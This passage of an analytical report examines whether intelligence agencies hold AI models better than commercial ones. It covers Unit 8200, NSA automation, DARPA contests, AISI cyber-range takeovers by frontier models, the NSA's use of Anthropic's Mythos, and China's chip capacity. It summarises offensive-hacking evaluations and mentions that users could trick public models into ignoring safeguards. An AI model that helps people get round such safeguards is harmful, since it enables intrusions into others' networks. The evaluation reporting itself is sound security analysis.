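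A hundred H100 chips could do this in about 24 days at 40% utilization, and an army could easily hide a hundred chips in an ordinary data center. The 90-day run on Colossus 2 would use about 50,000 times as much computation. But 200 billion tokens is about 1% of what Meta used to train its Llama 3 models in 2024, so the unit would probably have depended on someone else's model for most of its general ability.

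The project was still training its model in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had deployed it. The model has no public test scores to compare with those of commercial models. The army also bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft, so its own model evidently did not meet all its needs.

A model can also be useful to an army without being very accurate, so heavy use of a secret model is poor evidence that it is technically advanced. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that accuracy was not necessarily the main concern in the West Bank, where a vague suspicion is often enough to detain someone without trial. A smaller model already in use searched for Palestinians whose words suggested "troublemaking".

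Unit 8200 probably gained a lead in processing one kind of speech, but it was behind industry in general language models. It organized its team after seeing a commercial product, asked the company that made it for access, and then borrowed experts from industry.

### Training on classified American data

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, relaying MIT Technology Review, described a similar Pentagon plan with more help from the labs. AI companies would train separate military versions of their models on classified government data.

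A frontier model would be a better starting point than a modest one, because the secret data would add to abilities the labs had already paid to develop. Using one would also make the Pentagon more dependent on the labs. Whenever a lab released a much better model, somebody would have to repeat the training on secret data or let the military version fall behind.

In April 2026 the Pentagon's internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than a million users but handled only unclassified work, German reported. An official said the department wanted AI tools at all classification levels but would not give a timetable.

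### TURBINE

The NSA had automated some of its hacking long before modern language models, because it came to have too many implants for people to manage one at a time. In 2004 it had only 100 to 150, according to Softpedia's *The latest Edward Snowden leaks show the NSA can exploit computers*. Computerworld reported that the number later passed 50,000 and that the agency expected 85,000 by the end of 2013.

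The agency's solution was TURBINE, which Snowden's documents made public in 2014. A 2009 presentation described a system that would control implants in groups and allow the network to grow to millions. TURBINE had been running since at least the summer of 2010, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2014). The Intercept's *How the NSA Plans to Infect ‘Millions’ of Computers with Malware* stressed that the automation reduced human oversight. The leaked 2013 intelligence budget included $67.6 million for the wider program that TURBINE belonged to. Dark Reading's *Latest Snowden leaks show details of NSA TURBINE operation* noted that the NSA disputed the coverage. The system's intended scale does not prove that the agency installed millions of implants.

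Criminals were already using automation to control networks of hundreds of thousands of infected machines, and the Conficker worm had infected millions by 2009. The NSA's task was harder because it wanted to collect particular information without anyone noticing. Still, the published documents describe TURBINE as a way to manage existing implants and contain no evidence that it could discover flaws or invent attacks. TURBINE's records of what happened on tens of thousands of foreign computers could now be more valuable to an AI program than the software itself.

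### DARPA's two contests

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a public contest to automate the discovery of software flaws, called the Cyber Grand Challenge. In the final in August 2016, seven machines competed for 96 rounds without human help. Each had to repair unfamiliar programs while keeping them usable, and prove that it could exploit its rivals' copies. The programs ran on a stripped-down operating system made for the contest, a much simpler environment than the ones real software runs in.

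Each finalist had its own supercomputer with more than 1,000 processor cores. The machines mostly combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see what makes it fail. Symbolic execution treats inputs as unknowns and calculates which values would reach a particular part of the code. Mayhem, from the company ForAllSecure, won $2 million with 270,042 points, about 3% more than the runner-up. It then entered a contest for elite human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last of fifteen.

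DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, asked teams to find and repair flaws that the organizers had inserted into real open-source software. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams access to their models. The seven finalists found 54 of the inserted flaws across 54 million lines of code and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws already in the code. The average task cost about $152. Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung, won $4 million with about 393 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219 and Theori with 211.

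The finalists still used older methods such as fuzzing, but companies' language models helped them choose where to look and write repairs. DARPA funded the specialized systems and relied on industry for the general models. That same year GPT-5, a general model, finished 25th in one of the hardest public hacking contests, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. Mayhem, DARPA's best machine of 2016, had come last in a different contest, but GPT-5 could do far more than Mayhem, and a company had made it for general use.

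### Tests of general models in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over by completing a long chain of tasks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos also solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

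OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well as Mythos. gentic.news reported AISI scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos on a set of expert puzzles. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, described a newer version of Mythos that also completed Cooling Tower, a range that the April version had failed to complete.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network for a fictional research company. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak route planted for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

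| Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra cut this to 15.4 hours and $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

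The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what public users can do. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial internal access than AISI intended, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The result is strong evidence that the models can find their way through a well-built network, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. It provides no evidence about whether they can stay hidden.

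Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found the same weakness in stealth. The model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI, since the two organizations may have meant different things by "hardened" and Zero Energy's models began with some access.

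Scores on old flaws can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into exploits, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have seen some of the older ones in training.

Even with these limits, progress has been very fast. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat the new trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one. If an agency spent two years building a specialized tool, a general model could surpass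 it before it was ready.

### Aisle's case for the surrounding system

Some security companies think people give the model too much credit. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that the system around the model matters more, meaning the software that chooses which code to examine, checks the results and passes them to people who can fix the problem. Fort is chief scientist at Aisle, which sells such a system. Aisle had used models from several companies to find more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects.

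His team took two flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos and showed the relevant code to eight small, cheap models. All eight found the first flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD. Results varied widely on the second, subtler flaw, in OpenBSD, and only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model that uses 5.1 billion weights at a time, worked out the whole problem.

Fort acknowledged that his tests left out finding the right code to examine, which was a large part of what Mythos had done. The question about OpenBSD also contained a hint about where the flaw was. When another security company, Semgrep, gave earlier frontier models the right files without such hints, none of them found either flaw. But results varied with the setup. The Decoder reported that the firm Vidoc got Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

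After a reader's challenge, Fort's team also tested six models on a repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Three wrongly reported a flaw every time, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs. In a large program, false alarms can far outnumber real flaws. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 10% of the sound functions will produce about 10,000 false reports, so only about one report in a thousand will be real.

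This supports Fort's view that a cheap model needs a good system around it, but also means a better model can do some of the system's work. Tests on real software have not settled the matter. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and Aisle then found six more. But Mythos found 271 of the 423 security flaws that the Firefox browser's makers fixed in April 2026.

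Specialized models have beaten general ones at some narrower tasks. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* cites two IBM security models, with 4 billion and 20 billion parameters, that took the top two places at matching reported vulnerabilities to the correct type of weakness. This helps defenders, but it is a classification task that doesn't require a long plan.

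Attackers don't always need a frontier model. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that paired hacking software with cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks exploited familiar weaknesses in organizations that had neglected basic security. A foreign ministry with competent defenders would be a harder target.

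Zero Energy offers the clearest comparison, because AISI ran different models on the same network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and both Astra models succeeded every time, so the model made the difference. AISI acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the result does not rule out Fort's argument. On present evidence, general models now outperform the older specialized machines at long attacks on unfamiliar networks. A good system can still make up for a weaker model in searching known code for flaws.

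The distinction between specialized cyber tools and general models is also becoming less useful. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security version of a general model, outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Both Aisle and a government agency can put a better model into their systems as soon as one becomes available.

### Where secrets help most

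Secret data should give an agency the biggest advantage when the answer depends on facts outsiders cannot get. The model's skill matters more when everyone has the same information and the difficulty is working out what to do with it.

| Task | What probably matters more | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding private speech in a little-recorded dialect | Secret data | Few examples exist online |
| Finding out who met whom, or who works on a weapons program | Secret data | No amount of reasoning can replace a missing record |
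| Choosing a target and a time to attack it | Secret data | Maps and past operations reveal how the target works |
| Staying hidden from a particular security team | Secret data | General models have improved little at this, and agencies know what defenders missed |
| Finding new flaws in open-source software | Model and surrounding system | Everyone can read the code |
| Turning a new flaw into a working exploit | Model | Old exploits may not help with it |
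| Crossing an unfamiliar network | Model | The attacker must adapt to things nobody recorded |
| Attacking a published encryption method | Model | The mathematics is public |

Stealth is the least certain advantage, because agencies do not publish how often their targets catch them. It could also be the most important, since an intelligence agency usually wants to stay in a network for years.

An agency can now get a capable model without asking a lab. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that an open-weight Chinese model had matched the June version of Mythos on three new ranges, although neither completed the hardest one. In July AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in offensive cyber work. If the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the best closed models can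 handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can.

A good map or a stolen password might easily make up for that on a particular target. Neither would help an agency solve a new mathematical problem or find flaws in software it had never attacked. Other governments can also download the same model and add their own secret data to it.

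## How intelligence agencies get frontier models from the labs

An agency can download an open-weight model without asking anyone, but the most capable models are closed, and only the labs can supply them. In 2026 the NSA took unusual steps to keep access to one of these models, Anthropic's Mythos, after its parent department banned the company.

### From the lab to a classified network

An intelligence agency first needs a contract, which sets the price and what the agency may do with the model. A contract signed by another part of the government may not cover it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in May 2026 OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the NSA needed a separate deal.

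The lab then usually adapts the model. A commercial model may refuse ordinary NSA work, such as summarizing a document marked secret or explaining how to break into a server. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. These models refuse less often when they handle classified material and are better at reading intelligence documents and foreign languages. That January, OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies can run in their own Microsoft cloud. Labs base such products on their commercial models, so the products suit an agency's work better but are no more advanced.

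Next, officials have to approve the model for a classified cloud, usually Amazon's, and the cloud company has to install it there. Classified networks never connect to the internet, so staff must bring in the weights and supporting software under strict controls. Running the model also requires suitable chips, which were scarce on these networks in 2026, although Amazon had announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud in 2025.

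Much of this work has to be repeated with every update. A lab can replace the model behind its public service overnight, but a new version on a classified network needs more testing and another installation. Sometimes it also needs new hardware, as the newest versions of ChatGPT did.

Politics can cause delays too. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies' technology leaders had no clear direction on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks. The cybersecurity agency CISA received full access around June 10, two months after the model's launch, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The White House had still not set clear rules for what CISA should do with it.

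### How far government versions trail

The known delays range from four days to more than a year.

| Model | First available outside government | Available to an agency | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Offered for top-secret networks in May 2024 | At least 14 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Offered for secret networks in November 2024 | About 5 months |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected organizations | CISA, June 2026 | About 2 months |
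| A version of Gemini | 2026 | Pentagon, 2026 | 4 days |

The two shortest delays are probably weak evidence about classified work. The Pentagon official who described the Gemini case did not say which network the model was on, and the department's main AI platform handled only unclassified work that spring. CISA mostly protects civilian agencies and infrastructure. The other two cases suggest a delay of roughly five to fourteen months for classified networks. The delay may be longer in practice, because a company can announce a product before agencies are allowed to use it. Two cases are too few to show whether the delay is shrinking.

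Even a five-month delay is a serious handicap at the current pace. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a five-month-old copy can handle tasks about half as long as the newest model can, and a 14-month-old copy about an eighth as long.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By February 2026, it was the only company that had supplied AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

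Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how the military could use Claude. Unnamed Pentagon officials told The New York Times that Anthropic began with 25 pages of restrictions and that months of talks reduced these to two. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, which carried that report, adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected on principle, arguing that a missile manufacturer doesn't tell the government whom it may attack.

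The rest of the dispute is public because it went to court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its dates from the judges' opinion. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its models, and the company refused on February 26. On March 3 he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", a label that American companies rarely receive. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September. Meanwhile, the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI.

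By August, Pentagon officials said close to 100% of the military systems that had used Anthropic's government model had switched to other frontier models. In July the Air Force told contractors to purge Anthropic's software by September 1, but within a month it told them to disregard that order for the time being.

### How the NSA kept Mythos

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations in April, a month after the ban. On April 19, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was among them. One of the sources said other parts of the Pentagon were using the model too. Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report, according to its story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), but several later reports agreed that the NSA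 had the model.

In May, unnamed officials told The New York Times that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorized the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model. Anthropic and the government were also finalizing a classified contract that left out the words "any lawful use" and barred the agency from using the model on Americans' data. The NSA was therefore about to accept one of the two limits that its parent department had refused. White House officials thought this limit would hardly constrain the agency, because the law already restricts its spying on Americans.

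In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the software. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reported that the agency first tried the model on its own systems, then on Microsoft's, and only then explored using it for attacks.

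The government interrupted the arrangement in mid-June by imposing export controls on Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Amazon and other companies had warned that users could trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. On June 19 some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access, according to one of two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. A week later the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, including agencies, and at the end of the month it lifted the remaining restrictions.

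Around the same time, a claim by Senator Mark Warner about the NSA's own networks spread widely. He said the agency's director, Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Economist's defense editor later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood. The work was red-teaming, in which authorized testers attack a network to find its weaknesses. Testers often start with access that a foreign hacker would first have to gain, so Warner's version probably exaggerates the danger. But The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) relayed an Associated Press report that the model had found flaws in such systems. If the NSA had already owned an equally good model, it could have found and fixed many of these flaws itself.

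In August, current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA was running critical tests of whether Mythos could hack highly protected foreign networks. They called its use "experimental". One recently departed senior official said shutting it down would have been "unilateral disarmament". None of them gave their names, and nobody has published the test results.

Anthropic challenged two legal designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and the court had not decided by November 20, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* So the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic was still in force in November,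 with the NSA as the main known exception.

The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wanted access to "all" AI models, Defense One reported.

### What the NSA's persistence reveals

The NSA probably had nothing of its own as good as Mythos for finding and exploiting software flaws. It kept the model against its department's stated policy, which required a decision by the White House chief of staff. Officials would have had little reason to make that political effort for a model worse than the NSA's own tools.

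There are other possible explanations. The NSA needs to know what attackers could do with such a model, so it would want to test Mythos against American defenses even if it had a better one, but that doesn't explain the tests against foreign networks. The officials who defended the program may also have exaggerated its importance, or may not have known about a better model in another compartment. But senior people at the NSA, who would be more likely than most to know, were among those who argued for keeping Mythos.

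OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well as Mythos in public tests, but in May the NSA had no agreement that covered OpenAI's models. The NSA's attachment to Mythos is therefore better evidence that the agency had no equally good model of its own than that Anthropic was far ahead of the other labs.

The rest of the Pentagon says it had less trouble replacing Claude, which suggests that the leading models are fairly interchangeable for ordinary analysis and office work. When the department lost its only supplier of models for classified work, it turned to that company's competitors. This is weaker evidence against a secret government model than the NSA's behavior, because such a model might have been too sensitive to give to so many users.

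The NSA could still lead in what it connects to the model, such as private exploits and knowledge of foreign networks. Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, works closely with the NSA and is building infrastructure to let its operators switch between models from any supplier. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that operators might even want an open-source Chinese model. An organization that plans to change models often has good reason to put its secret work into the parts that stay the same.

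### The labs' unreleased models

The best general models are usually ones the labs have not released. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that each major model spends months inside the company being tested and refined before the public sees it. The labs have a growing reason to wait, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to a lab if its competitors can't use it. The article warns that the gap between internal and public models could widen, and that some important systems might never be released.

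The article, published in August 2025, described policymakers as "flying blind" about these systems. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested some models before release, but only by agreement with the companies. In May 2026, several companies signed broader agreements to show the government their models early, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

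An executive order of June 2 gave the intelligence side of government a larger role by telling the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained that a developer can decline to hand over a model but "can't decline the label" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Developers may not learn how their models scored, because the order lets the NSA's director decide when to tell them.

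The NSA may know more about unreleased models than these rules suggest. VandeHei reported, without naming his sources, that the agency examines these models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has held several back. He also wrote that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to red-team the top models. Outsiders may be learning less. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results.

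Officials still depend on what a lab chooses to show them and when. A lab can easily hand over a finished model for testing before release, but the voluntary arrangements don't guarantee that the NSA sees half-trained models, failed experiments or versions that only a few of the lab's own researchers use. The agency learned of the labs' progress against encryption because the labs told it.

### Ahead of the public, behind the lab

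A government has privileged access when it can use a lab's model earlier, more fully or with fewer restrictions than the public. If the lab eventually releases the model to everyone, early access divides the waiting time in two:

time the lab holds the model back = state's lag behind the lab + state's lead over the public

OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months. An agency that received it 30 days before release would have been one month ahead of the public and six months behind OpenAI. During those six months, OpenAI could have used the model to help develop the next one. Earlier access could have given the agency a longer lead over the public.

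Fewer restrictions can matter as much as an early start. The public Fable is essentially the same model as Mythos with different access and guardrails, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. An NSA hacker may thus be using nearly the same weights as an ordinary subscriber, but the hacker's version will help him break into a server. Someone who sees only the results could mistake it for a secret, more powerful model. The advantage disappears if someone finds a reliable jailbreak for the public version, or if another lab releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

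This kind of lead is also easy to lose. According to the official who disputed Warner's story, the NSA's red teams lost access to Mythos in June because they had it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for companies and other organizations. An agency that owned its model could have kept using it.

### Britain's route

Britain got early access to Mythos by a more open route. British intelligence officials have said they can use it through AISI. Like the United States, Britain has access to a frontier model but no known state model that matches it.

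An ally's access also depends on the US government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the June controls covered foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Washington lifted the controls after about three weeks, but a longer order could have left an ally with only the models already on its own machines or open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

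## What the Chinese state has beyond its private AI companies

A Chinese company would be far less able to refuse its government than Anthropic, which could refuse the Pentagon's terms and fight the consequences in court. The Chinese state can therefore probably get more access to its companies' best models than the US government can get to those of American companies, but that doesn't mean it has better models of its own.

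### What the state can demand

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. The Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, could use this law to ask a lab for user data, a copy of its model weights or help from its engineers. Agencies are supposed to respect people's legal rights, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company has little chance of successfully challenging a request.

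Communist Party rules also call for a branch in any company with at least three party members, and many technology firms have one. State investors have influence too. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. In 2025 the government set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, officials push companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, equipment and people.

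None of this proves that a particular lab has handed over a model or that officials direct its research. The state can only compel a company to hand over what it already has, so taking DeepSeek's newest model would not put an agency ahead of DeepSeek.

### State laboratories and military universities

A state-backed laboratory once had the largest known language model. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which the science ministry and the city government support, announced Wu Dao 2.0. The model had 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, although it used only some of them at a time. More than 100 researchers worked on it. Much of the project's expertise then went to private companies. Its leader, Tang Jie, co-founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin, who also worked on Wu Dao, founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

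The other state laboratories have worked closely with companies. In 2021 Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Huawei trained PanGu-α, a model with 200 billion weights. They used 2,048 Huawei chips, which had about the same combined peak speed as 530 Nvidia H100s. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1, a model for scientific work. It built the model on Alibaba's Qwen3 and trained it further on 5 trillion tokens, half of them scientific.

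The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to China's top military command, designs the Tianhe supercomputers. It has long experience with large machines, but outsiders don't know how many people there could train a frontier model. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that NUDT's published work on language models includes several papers about using DeepSeek. Engineers at the state aircraft maker AVIC also use DeepSeek. A senior figure at its Shenyang design institute, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, praised DeepSeek in May 2025 as a source of new research methods.

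### Supercomputers left off the rankings

China stopped submitting its fastest supercomputers to TOP500, the public ranking. By 2021 two of them, Sunway OceanLight and NUDT's Tianhe-3, had passed 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps run the ranking. Frontier became the first American machine to do so officially in May 2022. China was therefore ahead for about a year without announcing it. The Sunway machine was not fully secret, though, since a team using it won supercomputing's best-known prize in November 2021.

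These machines are much less impressive for AI. Engineers designed them for scientific simulations, which need more precise arithmetic than training a language model does. In 2022 researchers from Tsinghua University, BAAI and other institutions published BaGuaLu, a system for training very large models on the new Sunway machine. Using more than 37 million processor cores, they trained a model with 14.5 trillion weights at slightly over 10¹⁸ lower-precision operations per second. An H100 at 40% utilization manages about 4 × 10¹⁴, so

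10¹⁸ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500

About 2,500 H100s could have done the same work. A secret successor would need to be more than 500 times as fast to match the planned build of Colossus 2.

### Horinger and the shortage of chips

Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers, but it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated this figure for Epoch AI from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building to estimate how much heat its computers give off, and therefore how much power they use. They used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI hardware, and three of them were already running.

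The Horinger site had an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. A search of China's main data center regions found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Even so, 81,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days at 40% utilization would perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly ten times outside estimates for training GPT-4.

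Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. The cost per H100-equivalent would be about $31,000 at Oracle's price for Nvidia chips, with the same allowance for buildings as in the estimate for the American agencies. Horinger also uses nearly twice as much power as Colossus 2 would for the same computing. China has plenty of electricity, so the number and quality of its chips limit it more than power does.

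Epoch AI expected Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's main bottleneck was high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. The company had been using up a stockpile of foreign memory and processor parts. If it relied only on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

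Chinese companies can still do a lot with domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines, among other results, the delivery company Meituan's report that it had trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a larger project, which would use 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DTs. That chip has about half the speed of an H100, so the cluster would roughly equal Horinger. Epoch AI thought Huawei could get enough memory for about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. The DeepSeek cluster would use half of those, and a secret government cluster of the same size would take nearly all the rest.

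### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling gives China access to better hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Court cases and news investigations directly account for fewer than 300,000. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that sent much of it to China.

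Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would help a secret program hide its chips, because the manufacturer's records wouldn't show that they went to China. But Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, which could be a serious problem in a large cluster that has to run for months.

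Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count everything they could use.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Problem for a secret training run |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | Nearly half is H20 chips, which are better at running models than training them |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | They are scattered, and Nvidia does not service them |
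| Domestic chips | 904,000 | Their software is less mature, so they often work below their rated speed |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | Foreign companies control the buildings and can see how customers use them |

The total is about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI services would need, was almost the same. This agreement is encouraging, but both authors acknowledged that their estimates involved a lot of guesswork.

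### Could the state pool enough for a frontier run?

ChinaTalk counted about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. If Beijing had seized every AI chip in the country, it would have had only about as much computing power as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's count, four other American labs had between 600,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents each.

The state would not need them all for one run. Suppose it took a quarter, or about 454,000 H100-equivalents, for 90 days. At 40% utilization the run would total

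454,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations

This is a third of what the planned Colossus 2 could do in the same time. A utilization of 25% might be more realistic for mixed hardware spread over many sites, which would reduce the total to about 9 × 10²⁶. That is close to what the American agencies could do if they spent all $9 billion on one cluster.

China could therefore probably carry out a very large secret training run, but doing it well would be harder. Nvidia and Huawei chips use different software and cannot easily share the work of training one model, so the state would do better to take a few large clusters that use the same type of chip. It would also need chips for experiments before the run, and again for the next model. Taking a quarter of the country's chips would slow the services of companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and their engineers would notice even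 if they were not allowed to say why.

The companies' progress is modest evidence that the state has not taken a large share of the country's scarce chips. Chinese models got closer to American ones in 2026, and they would probably have fallen further behind if it had. A training run on a few tens of thousands of chips would not affect the companies so visibly, but it would also be too small to give the state much of an advantage over them.

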